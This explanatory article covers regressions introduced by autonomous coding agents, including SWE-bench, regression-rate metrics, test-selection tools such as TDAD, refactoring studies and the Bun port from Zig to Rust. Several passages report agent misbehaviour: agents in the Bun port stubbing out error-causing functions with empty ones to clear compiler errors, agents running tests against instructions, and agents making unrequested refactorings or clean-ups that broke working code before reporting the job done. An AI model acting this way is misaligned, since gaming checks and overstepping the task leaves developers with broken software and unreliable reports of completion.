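# Regressions and correctness in codebases changed by autonomous coding agents, and the limits of testing as feedback

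## How a coding agent changes a codebase, and what counts as a regression

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a codebase, edits its files, runs commands and submits a change with little or no human help. A codebase is all the files that make up a piece of software. Programmers keep it in a repository, which stores every earlier version as well as the current one. Much of the work is on programs that people already use, so a change has to do something new without breaking what already works. When behaviour that worked before a change fails after it, programmers call the failure a regression.

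Regressions are older than coding agents. Software projects collect bug reports and requests as "issues", and many projects label them by kind. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counted 2,289 labels on the issues behind its programming tasks, all of which human programmers had resolved, and 39 of those labels marked a regression. But an agent can write, test and submit a change before any person has read any of it, so much then depends on what the tests can catch.

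### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off every order of 100 or more. Somewhere in its codebase a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) works out the price:

```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 90 / 100
    return total
```

The sign `>=` means "at least". The shop now wants to give members a further 5% off, so a developer asks an agent to add the discount.

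The agent first has to find the function to change. Real codebases are usually too big for a model to read whole. Those that Jimenez and colleagues used average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the typical human fix changes around 15 lines in a single function. The model therefore works inside a scaffold, the software that runs its commands and returns the output as text. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a scaffold called SWE-Agent, which gives the model a search tool, a file viewer that shows only 100 lines at a time, and an editor that checks the code for obvious mistakes. The model chooses each command based on the last output, so it works from the fragments it has retrieved and what it learned in training.

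Having found the function, the agent rewrites it:

```
def price(total, member=False):
    percent_off = 0
    if total > 100:
        percent_off = 10
    if member:
        percent_off = percent_off + 5
    return total * (100 - percent_off) / 100
```

The members' discount is there, and the layout is arguably better because a third discount would now be easy to add. But "at least 100" has become "more than 100", so an order of exactly 100, which used to cost 90, now costs 100.

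The agent then runs the shop's two tests, which check that an order of 50 costs 50 and that an order of 200 costs 180. It adds a third, which checks that a member's order of 200 costs 170. All three pass. If one had failed, the agent would have read the error message, revised the code and run the tests again, repeating this generate-test-correct loop until they all passed.

Once the tests pass, the agent reports that the job is done and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect before it goes in. A continuous integration server, which automatically builds the program and tests every proposed change, runs the same three tests, and they pass again. A reviewer reads the changed lines and may or may not notice the missing equals sign. Someone merges the pull request into the shared codebase, and later changes build on it. After the next release, non-members whose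 orders come to exactly 100 start paying 10 too much.

### Why passing tests leave room for a regression

A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. For the shop's two tests, the oracle was the discount rule, which a programmer used to work out that 200 less 10% is 180. An older version of the program can also be the oracle. Running the old and new functions on an order of 100 gives different results, 90 and 100.

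Choosing a test's input and determining its expected result are separate tasks, and different parties can do them. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, recommend recording who proposes the input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation. In the shop's case, an agent that chose to test an order of 100 might still have copied the expected price from its own faulty code.

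A project's tests together form its test suite. Programmers often treat the suite as a statement of what the program should do. It is a partial statement, because it specifies the expected output only for the inputs somebody chose to test.

| Order (non-member) | Price before the change | Price after the change | Does a test check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | no |
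| 200 | 180 | 180 | yes |

If order totals are whole numbers and the discount rule has the form "10% off from T upwards", any T from 51 to 200 passes the two original tests. That makes 150 possible rules, of which the shop wants one. Adding a test at 100 rules out every threshold above 100 and leaves 50 rules. Adding another at 99 leaves only the correct one, provided that the program follows a rule of this form. A function that charged nothing for orders of exactly 137 but otherwise applied the correct rule would also pass all four tests.

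A test suite is weak if some wrong versions of the program also pass it, and every suite for a program of realistic size is weak to some degree. Liang and colleagues therefore conclude that passing tests do not by themselves show that two versions of a program behave alike.

It also means that a regression is different from a failing test. The handling of the order of 100 regressed although no test failed. A test can also fail when nothing has regressed. If the shop had decided to start its discount above 100, the agent's edit would have been correct, and a test that still expected 90 would have been out of date. Whether a changed behaviour is a regression depends on what the people responsible for the program wanted to keep, which the code alone may not show. A mistake in the members' discount would be an ordinary bug, since there was no earlier working behaviour to lose.

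The kind of change determines how much of the old behaviour must survive. A bug fix alters behaviour that was wrong. Feature work adds behaviour the program did not have, as the members' discount does. Refactoring changes the structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same, for instance by moving all the shop's discounts into one table, so any change in what the program does is a fault. Liang and colleagues count an agent's repeated rewriting of code as refactoring only if it aims at a better structure and preserves behaviour.

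Test-driven development, an older discipline, separates these kinds of work. The programmer first writes a failing test, then writes enough code to make it pass, and only then improves the design while keeping the tests passing. The shop's agent did the last two steps in one edit, and the restructuring, which nobody had asked for, caused the regression.

### The SWE-bench task format

Most measurements of coding agents build on a task format that Jimenez and colleagues introduced with SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). The tasks come from the history of real projects on GitHub, a website where many programmers keep their repositories.

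The researchers gathered about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests for each candidate twice, once on the old code and once with the human programmer's fix added. They kept a candidate if the software installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests relied on names introduced by the human fix, because nobody could guess those names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

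A task consists of the text of the issue, a snapshot of the repository from just before the human fix, and two lists of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the human fix is in. They check whether a change does what the issue asks.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether a change has broken something that worked, so they are the format's regression check.

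The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from sympy, a Python program for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on exactly that text and requires the result `2*x/(x-1)`.

The agent receives the issue and the snapshot, but not the tests from the human fix. When the agent submits a change, the evaluation software restores the snapshot, adds those tests, applies the agent's edits and runs the tests on both lists. A task counts as resolved only if they all pass, and a test that fails to run counts as failed. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

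In this format, the issue would be the shop's request for a members' discount, the fail-to-pass test would check that a member's order of 200 costs 170, and the two old tests would be the pass-to-pass tests. The agent's change would count as resolving the issue.

A SWE-bench score doesn't show how many regressions an agent caused. A partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a failure to produce any usable change all count as unresolved, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) makes explicit. To count regressions, researchers have to check the individual results for pass-to-pass tests that now fail. Even those results cover only part of the program, because the tests come only from the files that the human pull request edited, as Brand and Denain point out.

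SWE-bench Verified is the version that researchers have used most. To build it, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers checked each task. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then selected 500 of the tasks that passed. Brand and Denain report that 87% of these are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of the 500 tasks, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Results on this set are therefore good evidence about small, clearly described fixes to well-known Python code, but rather weak evidence about refactoring.

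Other benchmarks extend the format. The SWE-bench website lists a multilingual set of 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, and another of 480 tasks whose issues include images. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) also describes FEA-Bench, which focuses on new features, and SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and harder.

### What agents can do in late 2026, and how much they write

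In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original tasks. It was hardly an agent in the present sense, since it received a selection of files and wrote a single set of edits without being able to run anything. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI measured 33.2% for its GPT-4o model in August 2024. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in the last ranking in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, dated 1 September 2026. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has stopped running the benchmark on new models because there is so little room left for scores to improve.

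Some of that rise may come from models having memorized the solutions, since the tasks and their solutions have been public for years. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark for this reason in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that SWE-bench Pro scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also withdraws the recommendation, because roughly 30% of the tasks are faulty. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but agents have clearly improved, and a request like the shop's is now routine work for a good one.

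GitHub published its annual count of activity, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. More than 40% of the pull requests opened on the site in September began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. Over the year to the end of September, projects on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests from people and agents. Programmers and agents also uploaded code 17.9 billion times, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, as Constantin (2026) notes in *GitHub Universe*. EconoTimes cautions that these figures measure activity on the platform, not the quality of the software.

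Other counts are lower, partly because they cover different projects and earlier months. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of critical open-source software, where the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for traces that agents leave in files and in the record of changes, and estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. Both methods miss agents that leave no trace, so the true shares are probably higher. According to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), agents are already ubiquitous in newly created projects and have built a large proportion of them almost entirely.

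The share is harder to establish inside companies, and nobody has measured it for the whole industry. Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

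## How a change breaks code it was not meant to touch

Suppose the shop's refund page also uses `price`, calling it again with the original total to work out how much to pay back. Someone who paid 90 for an order of 100 last week now gets 100 back, although nobody edited the refund page. The page relied on the undocumented assumption that `price` would always return the same result for the same order, so even a deliberate and correct change to the discount would have broken it.

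A function's callers are the pieces of code that use it. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces practice tasks for coding agents, has a category of "ripple regressions", in which a small edit breaks callers that rely on a boundary condition, an ordering or a default. The failure then appears some distance from the edit.

### Routes from an edit to distant behaviour

*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a case from Checkmk, a monitoring program. When Checkmk had no record of a network link's state, its code used `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, and fell back on traffic counters to judge whether the link was up. A refactoring replaced `None` with an empty list. A human reader would take both to mean that there was no record, but a later check treated anything other than `None` as real information. Checkmk therefore skipped the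 traffic counters and reported the link as down.

Calls can also affect each other through data they share. Suppose the agent speeds up `price` by storing each result in a table under the order's total. A member orders goods for 200, and the table now holds 170 for that total. The next customer, who isn't a member, also orders goods for 200 and pays 170. A test that computes only the non-member's price would pass, because the fault appears only if a member's order with the same total was priced first.

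*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar, real example. A Python library let users supply a function that adjusts a list of fields, and many users supplied a generator, which yields its values only once. The task was to change the order of two steps. In the new order, the library read the generator twice, and the second read returned nothing. Storing the values in a tuple, which can be read repeatedly, fixes the problem in one line, but all eleven models tested got the task wrong.

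Inheritance also links code in ways that are easy to miss. A subclass uses its parent class's code except for the parts it replaces. For example, the shop's `WholesaleOrder` might replace its parent's `discount` method to give wholesale customers a special rate. If an agent rewrites the parent's `total` to calculate the discount itself instead of calling `discount`, those customers lose their rate. The parent class still works, and the file that defines `WholesaleOrder` has not changed.

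Sometimes the fact a contributor misses is about the user's machine rather than the code. Patel and colleagues describe such a case in pytest, a popular Python testing tool. A contributor changed how pytest recognizes a virtual environment, a folder in which a project keeps its own copies of libraries. The new code looked for a standard marker file that environments from the package manager conda lacked, so pytest began to collect test files from installed libraries. The change had passed its tests and review, and the regression surfaced 23 days after the merge.

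Upgrading a library can change a program's behaviour even if the program's own code stays the same. In one upgrade task from *Update from Hell* (2026), a library had changed how it handled numbers, and agents had to connect that change to the program's own comparison code and to what users see when a number overflows. Some agents found the change in the library but missed helper functions or callers that it affected.

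### Noticing the damage is harder than repairing it

The pytest and generator cases come from Foresight-SWE, Patel and colleagues' benchmark. Each of its 212 tasks is based on two real pull requests, one that introduced a defect and a later one that repaired it, with a median of 88 days between them. The agent receives the task from the first pull request and no hint of the defect. Tests from the first pull request check whether the agent completed the task, and tests from the second check whether it avoided the defect.

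On average, the eleven models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but only 14.8% of cases were completed without the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 165 tasks, 52 of them without the defect. Five of the models fixed the defect 91% of the time when given a description of it, so lack of repair skill does not explain these results.

A human pull request contained the defect in all 212 cases, so these rates don't show that agents are worse than people. The selection also did not require that the behaviour had worked before, so some defects may be ordinary bugs in new features. Still, the gap between noticing and repairing is large, and prompting closes only part of it. Telling the agent to consider unstated edge cases raised Opus 5's defect-free share from 24.5% to 32.6%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.0% to 13.7%. In one task, Opus 5 avoided the defect after this prompt,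 but then made extra clean-up edits that broke the requested work.

Shi and colleagues found a similar gap with historical regressions. They searched for fixes whose descriptions named the change that caused the problem, then ran each fix's tests on the code before and after the fix. They kept a case if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, and if a language model judged that the code changes explained the difference. Of 522 candidates, they kept 172. In another 141, the tests did not fail on the supposedly faulty version, which suggests that programmers' notes about what caused a regression are unreliable. They did not run the tests on the version before the fault, so the evidence that the behaviour once worked comes from reading the changes.

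The researchers then picked 83 of the cases and set three tasks on each. In the first, agents saw the faulty change and had to name the lines at fault. The best pairing of agent and model named exactly the right set in 17 cases. That is a harsh standard, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at this task, named at least one correct line 44% of the time. Given a description of the symptom, the best pairing repaired 57 cases. Given a description of the intended behaviour, the best pairing wrote a working test for the regression in 64. Agents do better once someone has told them which behaviour matters, but when that behaviour is far from the edit, the existing tests are often their only source of this information.

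### Two regression rates

Researchers measure regressions in two ways. A patch is the set of edits that an agent submits. For each patch, let *n* be the number of pass-to-pass tests and *f* the number of those that fail after the patch:

```
test-level rate     = (sum of f over all patches) / (sum of n over all patches)
instance-level rate = (number of patches with f >= 1) / (number of patches)
```

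Suppose two agents each submit ten patches, with 100 tests per patch. Agent A breaks one test in each of five patches, so its test-level rate is 0.5% and its instance-level rate is 50%. Agent B breaks all 100 tests in one patch and none in the other nine, so both its rates are 10%. Agent A's test-level rate is one-twentieth of Agent B's, but its instance-level rate is five times as high.

Real damage can be as uneven as B's. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), 106 of 1,455 refactorings by models broke at least one caller, and 17 of those 106 broke more than 20 each. A test-level rate also gives more weight to tasks with many tests, so a single bad patch can outweigh dozens of harmless ones.

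*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) reports a task-level rate based on 194 feature requests and five refactorings for Scorch, a program of about 11,000 lines of Python that compiles calculations on large arrays of numbers. Scorch suits this benchmark because many features require edits to shared code, and its tests use random inputs and mostly compare the results with those of PyTorch, an established library. A task counts as passed if all the old tests and the new ones the agent wrote pass.

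| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (in Codex) | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 22.1% | 45.2% |

The newest Claude and Codex agents in the test broke existing tests less often than the versions before them, though both companies have released newer models since. The exception is GPT-5.4, which passed 77 tasks to GPT-5.3-Codex's 72 but produced 73 patches that broke existing tests, up from 56. Yan and Kjolstad conclude that pass rate and resistance to regressions do not always improve together. The five-task gain may be noise. The increase in patches that broke tests is less likely to be noise, but it comes from a single run per task. GPT-5.5's results show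 more directly why the two measures can diverge. In 19 of its 82 failures, every test it had written passed but an existing test broke.

Each task description also told the agent not to run the test suite. Some agents ran tests anyway, but the break rates mostly reflect edits made without feedback from the old tests. An agent that ran Scorch's suite before submitting could have caught every one of these failures.

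It is unclear whether people would do better. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's, but the two groups did different tasks, and a potential breaking change may not harm anyone. Regressions are the most common first failure for every model in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents a series of requests on the same codebase.

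### Choosing which tests to run

Running every test after every edit guards against these regressions, but it is slow in a large codebase. It is easy for Scorch, which has fewer than 300 test functions. The largest suite in Foresight-SWE has 28,074 pass-to-pass tests. At a tenth of a second each, they would take 47 minutes to run, or nearly eight hours over ten edits. Running only the tests near the edited file is quick, but in the shop example it would check `price` and skip the refund page.

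Regression test selection looks for a small subset of tests that still catches the damage from a change. *Synapse* (2026) gives the usual standard, which is that a selection is safe if it contains every test whose outcome the change can affect. If a program is deterministic, developers can get a safe selection simply by recording which code each test runs and choosing the tests that run the changed code. The other tests will behave as before, as long as nothing else has changed.

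Agents seldom work from such a record. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), most scaffolds leave the choice of tests to the model. Agentless, for example, runs the tests before the change, asks the model which of the passing ones relate to the edited code, and rejects any candidate patch that breaks one of those. It can miss a regression if the model omits a relevant test, and may discard a correct patch if the model includes an irrelevant one. The survey adds that the available analysis tools for Python can also miss relevant tests.

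Newer systems do part of this work by analysing the code. The system in *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) lists the callers of whatever a patch changes (12 in the paper's example) and reruns the tests that passed before. *StateHarness* (2026) searches for affected code when an agent changes a function's signature (its name and inputs) or deletes a file. It normally does not search when the agent edits only a function's body, for example by changing `>=` to `>`.

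Existing tests can also help an agent find the code it needs to change. In one task from *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), an agent without a selection of existing tests edited the wrong function and spent 28 steps on useless test scripts. With the selection, it ran a related test early, which led it to the right function.

### TDAD and its test map

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) makes the best-known claim that impact analysis reduces agents' regressions. The tool reads a Python codebase without running it and builds a graph of files, functions, classes and tests. The links record which file contains a function, which function calls another, which file imports another, which class inherits from another, and which test exercises which code. The tool uses names and folders to match tests to code, for example by treating `test_price.py` as a test of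 `price.py`.

When a file changes, the tool looks for tests that connect to it and scores each connection:

```
score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence
```

The weight depends on the type of connection, and the confidence expresses how far the researchers trust such links. Putting their standard values into the formula gives these scores:

| Connection between test and changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score | Priority |
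|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 | high |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 | medium |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 | medium |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 | low |

If a test connects in several ways, the tool uses the highest score. It selects up to 50 tests by default. A test of the shop's refund function would score 0.658, because that function calls `price`. The researchers chose the numbers by judgement and then let an agent adjust them by trial and error.

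The agent sees none of this. It gets a test map, which is a text file listing the related test files for each source file. It also gets short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

Alonso and colleagues tested the map on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that they ran on consumer hardware. They ran the agent with no extra instructions, with instructions to write tests first (test-driven development), and with those instructions plus the map. The regression rates exclude tasks for which the agent submitted no patch.

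| | No extra instructions | Test-first | Test-first and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The main reported result is a 70% drop in the test-level rate, from 6.08% to 1.82%. The researchers also found that test-first instructions without the map made results worse, which they call the "TDD prompting paradox". They suggest that the long instructions left less room for code in the small model's limited context, and that the agent attempted bigger fixes without knowing which tests they might break.

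However, about the same number of patches broke something in all three sets of runs, and the instance-level rate was slightly higher with the map than without it. (The paper prints 33.3% for the map, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%.) Alonso and colleagues prefer the test-level rate because breaking 322 tests is worse than breaking one. That is partly fair, but 322 failures can have a single cause. When every test fails, it is usually because the program no longer loads.

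Their list of severe cases shows how much depends on a few such patches:

| Task | No extra instructions | Test-first | Test-first and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 | 322 of 322 broken | 4 of 322 | 12 of 322 |
| astropy-8872 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | no patch |
| django-13089 | 4 of 352 | 352 of 352 | no patch |
| django-11532 | no patch | 148 of 148 | no patch |
| django-11299 | no patch | 103 of 103 | no patch |

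Without these five tasks, the baseline runs broke 156 of 8,491 tests (1.84%), the test-first runs broke 112 of 7,035 (1.59%), and the runs with the map broke 143 of 8,214 (1.74%). These rates are almost equal, and the test-first runs have the lowest. Of the 407 failures that the map appeared to prevent, 394 came from the five tasks, including 310 from astropy-13977 alone. The test-first runs did even better on that task than the runs with the map.

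Dropping the worst cases after seeing the results is not a fair way to estimate an effect, because a patch that breaks everything does real damage that a good tool might prevent. The remaining evidence is the number of such patches, which was three at baseline, five with test-first instructions and one with the map. These are too few to settle much. If the test-first and map runs were equally prone to total failure, six failures would still split five to one or more unevenly about a fifth of the time. An agent also doesn't need a map to discover that a program won't load, since running almost any test would reveal it.

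On four of the five tasks, the runs with the map avoided damage by submitting no patch. The test-first runs had no map but failed to submit a patch almost as often, 25 times compared with 26. This weakens Alonso and colleagues' explanation that the agent held back when the map indicated risk.

A second experiment used 25 tasks, a different small model and shorter instructions. No regressions occurred with or without the map, so the experiment cannot test the main claim. The model resolved eight tasks with the map and six without it. The map may well help a small model find the right code, as the old tests did in the wrong-function case, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence for that.

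Liang and colleagues likewise accept the lower test-level rate and find no matching fall in the share of patches that cause a regression. They also report two small trials of written test-first instructions with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One set raised the number of tasks passed from three to four out of 14, and another lowered it from eight to seven out of ten. Neither result supports a general rule about test-first prompting, and Alonso and colleagues expect that larger models may not show the paradox.

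## Refactoring and rewriting without changing behaviour

If the shop asks an agent only to tidy up `price`, the old version is the test oracle, because the new version should return the same price for every order. In the SWE-bench format, the task would have pass-to-pass tests but no fail-to-pass tests, because if a test of the program's results started passing, the behaviour would have changed. The old version can't be the oracle for new features, because it can't give the price for a discount it doesn't have.

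People still have to agree on what counts as behaviour. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) counts a program's outputs, errors, timing, and any stored data visible to other code. Taken literally, that definition would forbid making a program faster, which is often why someone wants the code rewritten. In practice, a team has to decide which differences its users would mind.

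### How a tidy-up changes the result

Each of these edits to the shop's code could pass for a harmless clean-up:

| What changes | Old code | New code | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation order | `reserve(item) and charge(card)` | `charge(card) and reserve(item)` | If the item is out of stock, the new code charges the card anyway |
| Error handling | An unreadable order stops with an error | The code catches the error and returns a price of 0 | Unreadable orders go out free |
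| Rounding | Discount and round each item, then add | Add the items, then discount and round | With 10% off, three items at 40.44 cost 109.20 in the old code and 109.19 in the new |
| Default value | `1 if qty is None else qty` | `qty or 1` | A quantity of 0 becomes 1 |

The first edit is especially hard to catch. Python evaluates `and` from left to right and stops at the first false result, so the old code never charged for an item it could not reserve. Both versions return false when the item is out of stock, so a test that checks only the return value passes.

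Conventional refactoring tools, which apply fixed rules, also make mistakes of this kind. Oliveira and colleagues examined 217 edits that one such tool, Rope, had made to a Python library. They found 13 distinct bugs, 12 of which Rope's developers accepted. In one case, a class called `WordList` extended Python's ordinary list and converted every string added to it into a `Word` object. Its `append` method did the conversion, and its `extend` method called `append` for each item. Rope was supposed to replace calls to `extend` with the method's contents and then delete the method. It deleted the method but left a call behind, so Python used the ordinary list's `extend`, which doesn't call the class's `append`. The program ran without an error, but the strings added by that call were not converted to `Word` objects.

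### Running the old and new versions side by side

Because the old program is the oracle, a developer can test a refactoring without knowing any of the right answers. The method is differential testing:

1. Generate many valid inputs, such as order totals with and without membership.
2. Run the old and new versions on each input, from the same starting state.
3. Compare the results, including errors.
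4. Inspect any input on which they differ.

Differential fuzzing compares two programs on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that automates this for small Python and Java programs. A language model first writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a function that searches a sorted list, the generator must produce sorted lists, and it should supply some numbers to search for that are in the list and some that aren't. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends any failures back to the model to fix. A fuzzer then alters the bytes, favouring changes that make either program run code it has not yet run. By default it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

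If both versions are deterministic, a single difference in their results for the same input proves that they are not equivalent. The new version may still be correct, because the old result may have been a bug or the input may be one that no real caller can produce.

Two versions of a function can agree on every input tested and still behave differently. Suppose a tidy-up of `price` changes `>=` to `>`, so that the versions differ only when an order totals exactly 100. If the developer compares them on 1,000 different totals chosen at random from 1 to 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 isn't included and the regression is missed. Running every line of both versions isn't enough to find it either, because orders of 50 and 200 do that without revealing the difference. Three totals chosen by hand, 99, 100 and 101, would find it.

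Dristi and Dwyer checked their tool on pairs of programs that larger test suites had already shown to differ. It detected every pair that differed by a single small edit, but only 92% of the pairs of separately written programs. Language models asked to judge the same pairs by reading them did worse on the separately written programs. Kimi K2.5 recognized 82% of those pairs as different, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%.

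DIFUZZI also compares only returned values and printed output, so it would miss the wrongly charged card. It counts two versions as agreeing if both fail, even with different errors. Each program also has to run in isolation, which is hard to arrange for a function deep inside a large codebase.

### How often models change behaviour when they refactor

An earlier study, *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), used differential fuzzing to measure how often models break code when they refactor it. The study used 364 problems with working solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three collections of short programming exercises. Six models received each solution twice, once with a request to make it faster and once to make it simpler. Both prompts told the model to return the code unchanged if it could not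 rewrite it safely.

This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers discarded 830 that timed out or failed to compile. They compared each of the rest with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted even one mismatch as a change in behaviour.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Of those, passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
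| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The share of rewrites that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Rewrites meant to simplify code changed its behaviour about as often as those meant to speed it up, although simplifying usually requires shallower edits.

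The existing tests caught 731 of the 933 faulty refactorings and missed 202. At most 2,807 refactorings passed the tests, so at least 7% of those had changed behaviour. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share of the faulty refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests exercise the same paths through the code, though the APPS programs are also more complex.

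The 19% to 35% range is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other five models are small enough to download, and none of them could run tests and correct its own code. An agent that could do both would have seen most of these failures. The 22% that the tests missed is more relevant, because such an agent would miss those too. But that figure comes from small standalone programs with few tests, and better models may make different mistakes.

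*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) on 450 files from 15 Java projects. The models removed 68% to 73% of the "code smells", patterns that an automatic checker flags as signs of poor structure. Each model saw one file at a time, without the project's tests or the files that depended on it. The researchers searched the new code for warning signs, such as missing public methods (those that other code can call) and altered assertions, and found some of both. They did not compare the old and new programs' results, so the study gives no figure comparable to the 19% to 35%. They conclude that the evidence does not show that behaviour was fully preserved.

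### What agents refactor in real projects

Agents also refactor when nobody has asked them to, as the shop's agent did. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits (saved sets of edits) that agents made in 1,613 Java projects. An analysis tool that recognized 103 kinds of refactoring compared the code before and after each commit. It found 51,412 refactorings, spread across 39% of the commits.

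Most of the refactorings are modest. Renaming a variable is the most common (7.6%), followed by changing a variable's type (6.8%). Among commits explicitly described as refactoring, the usual aim was to make the code easier to maintain (52.5%) or to read (28.1%). Removing duplicated code was the aim in only 1.1%.

More than a third of the refactorings (36.6%) were in commits whose messages did not announce any. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted very general words such as "add", "fix" and "change" as announcements. If an agent renamed a variable in a commit labelled "Fix login error", the commit would count as announcing a refactoring.

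Mixing refactoring with behaviour changes makes the old program much less useful as an oracle. If a commit only restructures code, any difference in behaviour between the old and new versions may be a bug. But if it also adds the members' discount, the versions should differ for members, and someone has to separate the intended differences from the accidental ones. Horikawa and colleagues therefore advise developers to have agents put clean-ups in separate commits.

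The researchers did not test the refactorings for correctness, so their data can't show how often the changes broke anything. Maintainers merged 87% of the pull requests, but that doesn't show that the changes preserved behaviour. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so the results are weak evidence about other agents.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Translating a program into another programming language changes every line but is supposed to preserve its behaviour. Agents are surprisingly well suited to this task because they can answer most questions about what the new program should do by checking the old one, and an established project may already have thousands of tests.

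The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite the 535,496 lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days for about $165,000.

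Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the Zig code and left improvements for later. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The translated code initially had about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents started replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

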